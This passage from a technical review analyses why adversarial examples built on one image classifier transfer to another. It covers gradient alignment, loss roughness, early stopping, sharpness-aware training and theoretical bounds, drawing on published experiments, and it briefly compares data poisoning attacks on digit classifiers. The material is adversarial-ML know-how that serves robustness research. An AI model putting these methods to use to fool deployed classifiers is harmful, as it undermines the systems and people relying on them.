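| Neural network | 0.50, 0.57 | 31%, 21% | 8%, 9% |

Under white-box attack, the high-complexity version of every kind of classifier did worse than the low-complexity version. The statistical test gave p < 0.01 for each classifier on both tasks. With ten repetitions, that is possible only if the high-complexity version did worse in all ten. Its gradients were also larger. Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient length of 0.16 for the high-complexity RBF SVM and 0.08 for the low-complexity one.

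The evidence that complex targets are more vulnerable is strong for white-box attacks but much weaker for transferred ones. Under transferred attacks, the gap nearly disappeared except for the linear SVM. The unregularized neural network was more sensitive than the regularized one but less well aligned with the surrogates, and these differences roughly cancelled out. They no longer did at a perturbation length of 2, where the average transferred error was 43% for the unregularized network and 37% for the regularized one.

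The malware results were similar. With five added features, a white-box attack got 57% of malicious apps past the high-complexity neural network and 35% past the low-complexity one. Transferred attacks got an average of 18% and 19% past them, respectively. However, the low-complexity network already missed 11% of unaltered malware, compared with 5% for the high-complexity network.

Demontis and colleagues divided each transferred error by the target's white-box error to test alignment separately from sensitivity. Across the 100 pairs of surrogate and target, the correlation between this ratio and the cosine was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on the malware. The malware correlation may be weaker because the attack changes only a few features, so the target's gradient at those features matters more than the cosine over all 5,000.

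These correlations are strong, but they are weaker evidence about deep networks than they seem. The 100 pairs come from ten classifiers, so they are far from independent. Six of the ten classifiers are linear, and for a linear target with this loss, the straight-line approximation is exact.

The account fails for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their output changes in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no increase. Yet perturbations of length 1 caused error rates of 42% to 54%, whichever surrogate was used to create them. One tree labelled a digit an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack that raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 flipped the label.

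### Why the regularized surrogates aligned better

The published cosines also suggest why a simple surrogate can beat a complex one. Two low-complexity linear SVMs trained on different images had an average cosine of 0.88, compared with only 0.14 for two high-complexity ones. The cosine between a high-complexity and a low-complexity SVM was 0.32 or 0.35, depending on which was the surrogate. A low-complexity SVM was therefore a better match for a high-complexity target than another high-complexity SVM was. Attacks from the low-complexity surrogate also transferred better, causing 28% error on the high-complexity target, compared with 9% for attacks from the high-complexity surrogate.

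A short calculation reproduces these numbers. Suppose each model's gradient combines a direction common to all models of its kind with a part peculiar to one training run, and that the peculiar parts of different runs are perpendicular. If a_A and a_B are the cosines of two models' gradients with the common direction, then

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = a_A\,a_B$$

Two high-complexity SVMs have a cosine of 0.14, so each has a = √0.14 = 0.37. Two low-complexity SVMs have a cosine of 0.88, so each has a = √0.88 = 0.94. The predicted cosine between a high-complexity SVM and a low-complexity one is therefore 0.37 × 0.94 = 0.35, close to the two observed values. For the neural networks, the predicted cosine is 0.72 and the observed cosine is 0.68. For the RBF SVMs, they are 0.76 and 0.75.

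On this model, the surrogate with the smaller peculiar part is better for both simple and complex targets. Regularization evidently shrinks the peculiar part. Demontis and colleagues measure much the same thing with a third metric, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies across training sets. But removing layers or parameters might not have the same effect as weight decay, and their experiments do not test this.

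### The symmetry objection

The cosine is open to Wu and colleagues' objection that a symmetric quantity cannot by itself explain asymmetric transfer. The full formula escapes the objection in part, because it also contains the length of the target's gradient. For two models A and B under the same budget,

$$\frac{\Delta L(A \to B)}{\Delta L(B \to A)} = \frac{\lVert g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert}$$

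The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions of transfer, so the model with the larger loss gradient has the larger increase in loss. The formula is therefore consistent with much higher transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 than in the other direction, if VGG-13 has a much larger gradient relative to its margin than DenseNet-121 does.

The size of the target's gradient cannot explain why two surrogates transfer differently to a third model, as DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 did to ResNet-18. The target is the same network in both cases, with the same gradient and margins, so the gap must come from a difference in how well each surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, either at the original image or later in the attack.

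This difference is consistent with symmetry, since the two cosines belong to different pairs of networks. But the cosine is an input to the formula, which doesn't explain why it would change with the surrogate's size. On MNIST, replacing a linear surrogate with an eight-layer one halved the transfer rate. Describing that drop as a loss of alignment doesn't explain what caused it.

### Gradients that turn during the attack

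One possible cause is that the surrogate's gradient changes direction as the attack moves away from the original image. In an iterated attack, the straight-line approximation applies to each short step and not to the whole perturbation. If step t adds the change δ_t at the point x^t, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L_T \approx \sum_t \delta_t\cdot g_T(x^t) = \sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert\,\lVert g_T(x^t)\rVert\cos\theta_t$$

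Suppose an attack takes ten steps of length 0.01 and the target's gradient stays at length 5. A surrogate whose steps all have a cosine of 0.6 with the target's gradient raises the target's loss by 0.3. If the cosine instead starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.06 at each step, the loss rises by 0.165. Measuring the cosine only at the original image would not distinguish these two surrogates. Swapping surrogate and target changes the attack's path as well as the gradient lengths, because the surrogate determines the steps.

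*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients over the steps of an iterative attack and found that, across many pairs of models, it tended to fall after the first few steps.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured how quickly a network's gradient changes direction. They shifted each pixel value at random by at most 1/255 and compared the new gradient with the original. On 200 ImageNet images, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 for ResNet-18 and 0.64 for ResNet-50. The larger ResNet's gradient was less stable, which fits the idea that its attack directions become outdated sooner. But size is not the only influence, since the Transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B have about the same number of parameters but averaged 0.90 and 0.36, respectively.

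A second experiment by Jiang and Chen shows that it matters where alignment is measured. They added random resizing and padding to an attack and tested whether the resulting change in alignment was related to which images changed outcome. Alignment at the original image did not help predict this in any of the eight pairs of surrogate and target. Alignment averaged over the ten attack steps was related to the outcome in all eight pairs, but the median correlation was 0.22, which explains only about 5% of the variation between images.

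Some of the misalignment is local fluctuation that an attacker can remove without changing the surrogate. Wu and colleagues averaged the surrogate's gradient over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity to the target's gradient than the ordinary gradient did, with VGG-13 as the surrogate for VGG-16 and with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate for VGG-13. The similarity rose as they averaged more copies.

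### Alignment across model sizes

Even in 2025 and 2026, few studies directly measure gradient alignment across model sizes. No study tracks both the cosine and the transfer rate as one family of networks grows, and the available figures come from studies with other aims.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) trained convolutional networks with about 8,000, 50,000 and 988,000 parameters to estimate the direction of motion in short films. An attack succeeded if it turned the estimated direction by more than 90 degrees. For networks of the same size with different random starting weights, the average cosine between input gradients was −0.08. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a perturbation built on one network would slightly help the other. Yet at a fixed budget, half of the perturbations transferred.

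The attack took up to 60 steps, so the starting gradient may have had little to do with where the attack ended. The sample is also tiny, with two networks of each size in the transfer test, and the average does not separate the sizes. Dhawan also tested 50 models based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. Their average cosine was 0.14, higher than that of the convolutional networks, and their perturbations transferred more often at the fixed budget, 61% of the time. But when each perturbation was scaled to the smallest budget that fooled its own surrogate, only 15% transferred, compared with 29% for the convolutional networks.

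The older evidence is no more precise. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network twice from different starting weights and plotted the angles between the two sets of gradients. They describe the gradients as somewhat correlated, but much less so after adversarial training with a one-step attack. They don't report an average cosine for this network or the wider version.

For large image classifiers, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.185 among its surrogates and 0.024 between surrogates and targets. Two random directions in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so 0.024 is well above chance. It is still far below the 0.5 to 0.6 typical of the neural networks in the digit experiments. In large classifiers, model size could change the cosine by only hundredths. A rise from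 0.02 to 0.04 would be easy to overlook, but it would double the predicted increase in the target's loss.

### Sensitivity across model sizes

Larger networks are often slightly harder to fool, even though weakly regularized digit classifiers were easier to fool in a white-box attack. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with ordinary training, a one-step white-box attack left the simple network at 27.5% accuracy and the wide one at 32.7%. Dhawan's smallest network needed a perturbation of 14% of the film's contrast to reverse its answer, while the medium and large ones both needed 19%.

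*RobustBlack* (2024) compared three adversarially trained ResNets. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, fooled ResNet-18 50.5% of the time, ResNet-50 43.8% and the still larger WideResNet-50 42.9%. But ten transfer attacks each fooled both larger networks slightly more often than ResNet-18. One of them, a momentum attack, succeeded 1.28% of the time on ResNet-18 and 1.68% on ResNet-50.

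In terms of the formula, the larger targets would be less sensitive but better aligned with the surrogate. This is plausible because the surrogate in most of the attacks was an ordinary WideResNet-50, which resembles the larger targets more than the smaller ones. But none of the ten attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time, so these differences deserve little weight.

Mao and colleagues also found, in local tests with many combinations of surrogate, training data and attack, that adversarial images with a larger gradient on the target tended to transfer better. But they measured the gradient at the altered image, after the attack. With cross-entropy loss, an image that has already fooled the target has a large gradient because the target gives the correct label a low probability. The large gradient could therefore be a result of successful transfer as well as a cause.

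### What the account predicts about size

On this account, enlarging the surrogate lowers transfer to a fixed target only if the surrogate's gradients become less aligned with the target's during the attack. A steeper loss on the surrogate makes no difference by itself. This is compatible with ResNet-18 transferring better than ResNet-101 in most ImageNet comparisons and with the lack of a clear effect among VGG networks, because alignment could change with size in one family and not in the other.

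On this account, adversarial examples from a fixed surrogate could transfer better, worse or equally well to a larger target. Predicting which requires measuring the target's gradient, its margin and its alignment with the surrogate. In the 2018 ImageNet result, the larger target was harder to fool in all 30 comparisons, which could be due to lower sensitivity relative to the margin, weaker alignment, or both. The white-box results make lower sensitivity a likely contributor, but they come from other networks and tasks.

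To separate the effects of gradient alignment and gradient size, an experiment could train several copies of each target size and measure the smallest perturbation that fools each copy in a white-box attack and in a transferred one. If the larger targets need 1.4 times the perturbation in both attacks, their lower sensitivity is enough to explain the difference. If the ratio is 1.4 in the white-box attack but three in the transferred one, alignment must have fallen as well. Repeating the experiment with surrogates of several sizes, and recording the cosine between the surrogate and target gradients at every step, would show whether the advantage of small surrogates exists from the first step or develops as the gradients change direction.

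## Whether complex surrogates produce overfitted perturbations

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new data. Similarly, a perturbation can overfit by exploiting details of the surrogate that other models lack. Demontis and colleagues argue that complex surrogates make this more likely. If so, overfitting could explain why a large surrogate's gradients align less well with the target's as an attack proceeds.

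### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A more complex surrogate has a more irregular loss, with more small peaks and dips around each image.
2. An attack that climbs this loss ends on a peak peculiar to the surrogate.
3. Other models lack that peak, so the perturbation raises their loss much less.

An example with one input shows how a perturbation could overfit to the surrogate. Suppose the attack can raise a number x from 0 to at most 1, and the target's loss equals x. A rough surrogate has the loss x + 0.1 sin(20πx), which has the same upward trend with added ripples. An attack that climbs in tiny steps stops at the peak of the first ripple, at x = 0.028. The surrogate's loss has then risen by 0.126 and the target's by only 0.028. If the ripples are a tenth as high, the surrogate's loss never slopes downwards, so the attack continues to x = 1 and raises the target's loss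 by 1.

The attack on the rough surrogate gets stuck in this example, so it is weak even on the surrogate. With 150,000 pixel values to change, an attack rarely gets stuck so early. It can push the surrogate's loss very high by exploiting ripples in many directions at once, but this has little effect on the target. The ten-step attack by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since it fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate almost every time but fooled VGG-16 less often than the one-step attack did.

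If this argument is right, perturbations from a larger surrogate should transfer less well to every target, provided the larger surrogate has the rougher loss. More attack steps should widen the gap between the small and large surrogates, because each step can fit the perturbation more closely to the details of the rougher loss. But on ImageNet, ResNet-18's average lead over ResNet-101 shrank when the attack took more steps.

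The argument does not depend on the target's size, because a peak peculiar to the surrogate is missing from small and large targets alike. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which an adversarial example from a simple surrogate fools both a simple and a complex target. In the same diagram, an example from a complex surrogate fails even on the same kind of classifier trained on different data.

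### Loss variance across retrained surrogates

Demontis and colleagues measured a surrogate's instability by retraining it. They drew several training sets from the same source, trained one surrogate on each, and calculated the variance of the loss ℓ at the original input x:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,w_D)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,w_D)\big]^2$$

w_D stands for the weights learned from training set D, and E_D is the average over training sets. If two retrained surrogates have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 on the same image, V is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. If the losses are 0.19 and 0.21, V is only 0.0001. A high V means that another training set would have given the attacker a different loss function to maximize, probably with its maxima in different places.

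On the eights-and-nines task, surrogates with a higher V transferred less well on average. For every kind of classifier, the strongly regularized version was the better surrogate in all ten repetitions on this task and in at least nine on the malware task. The strongly regularized surrogates also transferred about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data, which is another sign of stability.

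However, V measures roughness only indirectly. It compares the losses of different surrogates at one point, while the argument is about how one surrogate's loss changes from point to point. A perfectly smooth loss could still have a high V if it moved up and down between training runs.

Like the gradient's length, V depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. For the loss used in these attacks, doubling every score quadruples V. Weak regularization usually produces larger scores, so part of the relation between V and transfer could come from scale alone.

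They also noticed that fooling a strongly regularized SVM took a visibly larger perturbation than fooling a weakly regularized one. They attributed this to the loss of the weakly regularized, more complex model having peaks closer to the original image, although a steeper loss would have the same effect. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong label would therefore get a smaller, weaker perturbation from the complex surrogate. This difference in size cannot explain their transfer results, because they gave every surrogate the same perturbation budget.

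### The contrast with data poisoning

Data poisoning is a useful comparison because the attacker maximizes a different kind of loss. A poisoning attacker adds altered examples to the target's training data so that the target makes more mistakes once trained. The attacker first adjusts each example on a surrogate, by calculating how the example would change the retrained surrogate's loss on a separate set of validation images.

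Demontis and colleagues tested this on the eights and nines, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. The best surrogate was usually the one whose complexity matched the target's, rather than the simplest one. However, strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates tended to transfer better to linear targets. Among SVM surrogates, higher loss variance was even associated with better transfer. On a face-recognition task with 300 training images, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly.

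Demontis and colleagues explain that the poisoning loss is fairly stable for most classifiers, so gradient alignment matters more than variance. One plausible reason is that the loss adds up results from 1,000 validation images, and their individual fluctuations partly cancel. This is compatible with the overfitting argument, since a simple surrogate has no advantage where the loss is already smooth. But Demontis and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the results, and poisoning differs from attacks on trained models in many other ways.

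In some cases, poison built on a surrogate did more damage than poison built on the target itself, which supports the idea that attacks can stop at poor local maxima. The white-box attack used the target's own gradient, so gradient misalignment can't explain its weaker result. It had probably stopped at a poor local maximum that the attack on the surrogate avoided.

### Averaging out the ripples

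If roughness is what makes a perturbation fail on other models, removing the roughness should improve transfer, and it should help rough surrogates most. Wu and colleagues provide data for such a test. They built attacks with the averaged gradient, which uses m noisy copies of the image:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_S(x+\xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

L_S is the surrogate's loss, and each ξ_i adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. A narrow ripple in the loss pushes the gradient in different directions in different copies, so averaging largely cancels its effects. Averaging preserves the effect of a broad slope, which is the same in all the copies.

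Wu and colleagues tested whether the part of the gradient removed by averaging is specific to the surrogate. For one image, they split the gradient of the surrogate, ResNet-34, into the averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's label. The target, DenseNet-121, changed its label after a small step in the averaged direction but not after a large step along the remainder. This comes close to showing an overfitted perturbation directly, though only for that image.

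Their tables also allow a comparison of surrogate sizes, although they did not make it. The figures below are the percentages of images that fooled the target with a perturbation budget of 15/255.

| Target | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-34, averaged | ResNet-152, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 74.8 | 71.1 |
| VGG-19 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 |

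Averaging cut the smaller surrogate's lead from 6.1 to 3.7 points on VGG-13 and from 6.2 to 1.9 on VGG-19. On DenseNet-121, where the larger surrogate was already ahead, its lead grew from 1.0 to 4.9 points. ResNet-152 therefore gained more from averaging on every target, which is what we would expect if its loss is rougher. Among the paper's VGG surrogates, VGG-19 also gained more than VGG-13 on all three targets outside their family, although it was already the better surrogate without averaging.

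Some of the narrowing on the VGG targets may reflect that high success rates leave less room for improvement. Averaging removed about 45% of the failures on VGG-13 for both ResNets, and on VGG-19 it removed 50% for ResNet-34 and 52% for ResNet-152. The difference was clear only on DenseNet-121, where averaging removed 51% for ResNet-34 and 61% for ResNet-152.

The attack schedules also differed. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of 1/255, while the averaged one took five steps of 5/255 with 20 noisy copies at each. Both used the same number of gradient calculations, but taking fewer steps might itself reduce overfitting. Separate tests that used five steps for both attacks still found gains of 20 to 32 points, so averaging clearly helps in its own right. Those tests did not include both a small and a large ResNet, so they do not show which size gains more from averaging.

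Averaging did not help LeNet, the small and inaccurate network. Its one-step adversarial images fooled ResNet-20 29.0% of the time without averaging and 28.7% with it. LeNet's weakness as a surrogate therefore has little to do with local ripples. The result fits the explanation that LeNet's boundaries between classes are in the wrong place.

### Surrogates stopped early in training

Networks of different sizes differ in much besides roughness. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) avoided this problem by comparing a network with earlier versions of itself. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved a copy of each network after every epoch. They then used the saved copies to build attacks with a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and tested those attacks on separately trained targets.

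Partly trained models were much better surrogates than fully trained ones. An iterated attack built on a partly trained ResNet-18 reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 21.6% when the ResNet-18 was fully trained. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 5.6% and 35.4%. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after running the tests, but the same epoch was best across targets for all but one kind of attack, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

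The gaps were usually smaller on ImageNet. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 5.3% under an attack from a partly trained DenseNet-121 and to 17.1% under one from the fully trained network. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, early stopping made almost no difference.

To test whether roughness was responsible, Miller and Vosoughi measured the curvature of the loss, or how much the input gradient changes over a short distance. In every network except MobileNetV2, curvature reached a low point around the epoch whose attacks transferred best. They also compared ordinary iterated attacks with momentum attacks, which can move past small peaks because they carry some of the direction of earlier steps into the next one. Momentum helped more at epochs with higher curvature (average correlation 0.86).

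Gradient alignment only partly explained the changes in transfer. The cosine between surrogate and target gradients at the original image rose sharply around epoch 30, when transfer also improved, but in many pairs it then stayed high while transfer got worse. Rising curvature is a good candidate explanation for the later decline. The correlations deserve some caution because successive copies of one network resemble each other and are not independent observations.

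### Flatness or fewer non-robust features

A competing explanation is that early stopping may improve transfer because the surrogate relies less on non-robust features, rather than because its loss is smoother. A non-robust feature is an input pattern that predicts the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Several researchers had suggested that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so a surrogate taken from early in training would depend less on the non-robust ones.

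In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested the suggestion that networks learn non-robust features late in training. They made altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and another mostly non-robust ones, then trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on each and attacked ten ordinary targets after every epoch. Both surrogates transferred best part-way through training and then got worse. If networks learned non-robust features late, the surrogate trained on those features should have kept improving.

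They also reversed the test, using an ordinary surrogate to attack targets trained on robust or non-robust features. Attacks from the same surrogate training epoch worked best against every target. These results count strongly against the idea that early stopping works by favouring robust features over non-robust ones. They do not show whether networks of different sizes rely on the same non-robust features.

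Gubri and colleagues traced the advantage to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their standard schedule divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer to each of the ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the drop, the peak moved with it. With a constant learning rate, transfer did not peak, so shorter training alone cannot explain the advantage.

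The sharpness of the loss fell abruptly at the same moments. Sharpness here means how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change, so it differs from curvature with respect to the input. As training continued, sharpness slowly increased and transfer declined. To test whether sharpness mattered, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood of radius ρ:

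$$\min_w \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} L(w+e)$$

They used a much larger ρ than usual. The table gives average success rates over ten targets, with a budget of 4/255.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Trained with SAM and a large ρ | 48.8% | 85.5% |

On ImageNet, SAM raised the success rate by 31 points without a change in network size, far more than any difference in size did among the ResNets. Better accuracy cannot explain the gain, because SAM with a large ρ slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. Flatness in the weights is therefore a better explanation of the early-stopping advantage than a shortage of non-robust features, though SAM may also change other properties of a network.

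Weight flatness does not remove all the overfitting in the perturbation. Gubri and colleagues also used an attack that looks for regions where the loss is flat with respect to the input. On ImageNet, it raised the success rate from 17.8% to 26.2% with the ordinary surrogate and from 48.8% to 56.2% with the SAM surrogate. The gain was about the same in both cases, even though the SAM surrogate was already flatter.

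Gubri and colleagues got a different result with weight decay. Transfer was best when the surrogate used the same value as the target, and stronger weight decay reduced it. This conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to regularize the surrogate strongly. The conflict may come from the networks. ResNets rescale the output of most layers, so smaller weights need not make the whole function flatter. Either way, "less complex" is too vague to identify a good surrogate, because the effect on transfer depends on how complexity is reduced.

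### A bound on overfitting to surrogates

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the comparison with overfitting. It assumes that N surrogates and the unknown target come from the same population of trained models. For an adversarial example z, let L_P(z) be its average loss over the population and L_E(z) its average loss over the N surrogates. The attacker wants a high L_P but can only maximize L_E.

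Let z* be the permitted example with the highest L_P. The transferability error is how far the attacker's example falls short of it:

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

Adding and subtracting the surrogate losses splits the error into three parts:

$$TE(z) = [L_P(z^*) - L_E(z^*)] + [L_E(z^*) - L_E(z)] + [L_E(z) - L_P(z)]$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because z has the highest L_E. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E. This has the same form as a standard result about overfitting, with the surrogates in place of the training data and the adversarial example in place of the model.

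Yao and colleagues then limit that gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$TE(z) \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- R_N is the complexity term. Suppose a coin toss assigns each surrogate to one of two groups. R_N measures how well a single input can raise the loss on one group while keeping it low on the other. A high value means that an input can fit the quirks of individual surrogates.
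- β is the largest possible loss.
- H measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another, and it is lowest when they are independent.
- α is any constant above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1).

For fully connected networks with l layers, the complexity term has its own limit:

$$R_N \le \frac{(\sqrt{2l\ln 2}+1)\,BT}{\sqrt{N}}$$

B is the greatest length of an input, and T is the product of the largest weight norm at each layer, where a norm measures the size of a layer's weights. Going from two layers to eight raises the factor in brackets only from 2.7 to 4.3, but it can raise T far more, from 4 to 256 if every layer has a norm of 2. A deep network with small weights can still have a lower limit than a shallow one with large weights.

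Yao and colleagues recommend less complex surrogates only "in cases of overfitting". They describe a trade-off between low complexity and diversity, because very simple surrogates may resemble one another, and attacking several similar models does less to prevent overfitting to their shared quirks. In their experiments, they combined up to 18 networks of different depths and regularization strengths in one attack, and success rose as they added more. This supports their advice to use more surrogates but does not isolate the effect of making one surrogate smaller.

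The bound is of little use for a single surrogate. If losses lie between 0 and β, the transferability error cannot exceed β. For a guarantee with 95% probability, the square-root term alone exceeds β unless the attacker uses more than 90 surrogates. The formula shows which quantities could matter, but it cannot establish that a small surrogate transfers better than a large one.

The assumption of a single population is another weakness. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, point out that a ResNet surrogate and a Transformer target differ in design and training, so the target is not another draw from the surrogate's population. Yao and colleagues extend their result to different populations in an appendix, while Zheng and colleagues account for this difference in their main bound, which adds a penalty for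 the sharpness of the loss around the adversarial example and another for the discrepancy between surrogate and target. A smooth surrogate can therefore still transfer badly if it is too unlike the target.

### More parameters need not mean a rougher function

Most of the evidence so far concerns roughness at a fixed network size, so it applies to large surrogates only if larger networks have rougher losses. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a function often needs many parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Larger networks may therefore not have rougher losses, even though they can represent more complicated functions.

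Suppose a model has p parameters and fits n training examples, each made up of d numbers. If it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies, then its Lipschitz constant, or greatest steepness, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim c\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The factor c depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits it, and the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, about 10,000 parameters are generally enough to fit the data, but the square root is then 10 and falls to 1 only with a million parameters. Smooth fitting therefore takes about d times as many parameters as fitting alone.

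The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels with probability of only about exp(−nd/L²), because a smooth function of high-dimensional data stays close to its average almost everywhere. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

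The theorem requires noisy labels, weights of limited size and data for which smooth functions stay close to their average. Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a weaker limit of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the original limit to some data with more frequent extreme values. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended results of this kind to common classification losses.

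The theorem sets a minimum steepness for networks that fit the data closely. A small network that fits this closely cannot be smooth, whereas a large one might be, but the theorem does not show that large networks are smooth in practice. The minimum does not apply to networks too small to fit the data this closely or, as Bubeck and Sellke note, to networks whose training stops before they begin to fit the noise. Steepness is also different from rippling, and only ripples create peaks for an attack to overfit.

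The minimum possible steepness may be a poor guide to trained models, as the handwritten-digit networks illustrate. Going from two hidden layers to eight multiplied the parameters by 3.3, which lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of about 1.8. The deeper network could therefore have been smoother, yet it was the worse surrogate. Either training did not make it smoother, or something other than smoothness lowered its transfer rate.

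Measurements on trained networks suggest that deeper ResNets are rougher. Jiang and Chen found that ResNet-50's gradient changed direction more over a short distance than ResNet-18's. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied image networks from CLIP, a system that matches pictures to text. It measured how much a network's output changed as the fine detail of one image was blended into another. The score was 2.1 for ResNet-50 and 7.5 for ResNet-101.

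In the same experiments, Chang and colleagues lowered ResNet-101's roughness score from 7.5 to 3.0 without changing its size, by replacing its activation functions with smoother ones. ViT-B/16, a Transformer with more parameters than either ResNet, scored only 0.8. Parameter count was also a poor guide among Miller and Vosoughi's five surrogates. ResNet-18 had the lowest curvature and was the best surrogate, even though it has more parameters than DenseNet-121 or MobileNetV2. It is much shallower than both, so for these networks depth is a better guide than parameter count to which surrogate an attack will overfit.

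## Why the smoothest surrogate is not always the best

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of smoothing a surrogate and found that some of them reduced transfer. Smoothing may help by removing ripples in the surrogate's loss that perturbations would exploit without transferring. But they explain that a training method that smooths a network's loss can also turn its gradients away from the target's, which can outweigh the benefit.

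### Curvature and a lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. They average this over natural images:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(x,y)\big)\big]$$

A low σ means a smooth model. If λ_max is 4, moving 0.1 in the most curved direction changes the gradient by about 0.4 and adds ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the loss beyond the gradient's linear estimate. This extra loss grows with the square of the distance, so curvature matters more when the perturbation budget is large.

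Yang, Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that smoothness and gradient alignment together set a minimum for the transfer rate. Zhang and colleagues adapted the result to their own measure of curvature. In the version that follows from their corrected proof, S is the surrogate, T is the target, and ε is the greatest length of the perturbation:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_S+\gamma_T) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_S(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_T} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_T}\sqrt{2-2A}$$

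- α is the share of images on which the attack fails to fool the surrogate.
- γ_S and γ_T are the shares of unaltered images that the two models mislabel.
- A is the lowest cosine between the two models' input gradients on any image.
- c_S is a distance along the surrogate's gradient. Every perturbation that fools the surrogate has moved at least this far.
- c_T is a distance along the target's gradient. Every perturbation that moves at least this far fools the target.

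Curvature enters through the two distances. Let m(x) be how much the correct label's loss must rise before a wrong label wins, and let σ̄ be the highest curvature on any image. Then

$$c_S=\min_x\frac{m_S(x)-\tfrac12\bar\sigma_S\varepsilon^2}{\lVert g_S(x)\rVert},\qquad c_T=\max_x\frac{m_T(x)+\tfrac12\bar\sigma_T\varepsilon^2}{\lVert g_T(x)\rVert}$$

A perturbation can fool a rough surrogate after moving only a short way along the surrogate's gradient, because curvature accounts for the rest of the increase in loss. High curvature therefore lowers c_S and weakens the guarantee. Misalignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients also weakens it, because the perturbation may move up to ε√(2 − 2A) less along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's.

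Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate, neither model mislabels unaltered images, c_S is 0.9ε and c_T is 0.1ε. If the cosine is at least 0.9 on every image, the formula guarantees a transfer rate of at least 39%. If the lowest cosine is 0.5, the lower bound is −22%, which is uninformative because a transfer rate can't be negative.

For real networks, the bound is almost always too loose to be informative. A perturbation of length ε cannot move an input further than ε, so c_S is at most ε, and c_T is normally above zero if the target resists even one attack. The guarantee is then positive only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 on every image. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, yet attacks from ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time at a budget of 8/255. The bound helps identify which quantities to measure,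 but it cannot predict a transfer rate.

### Light and heavy adversarial training

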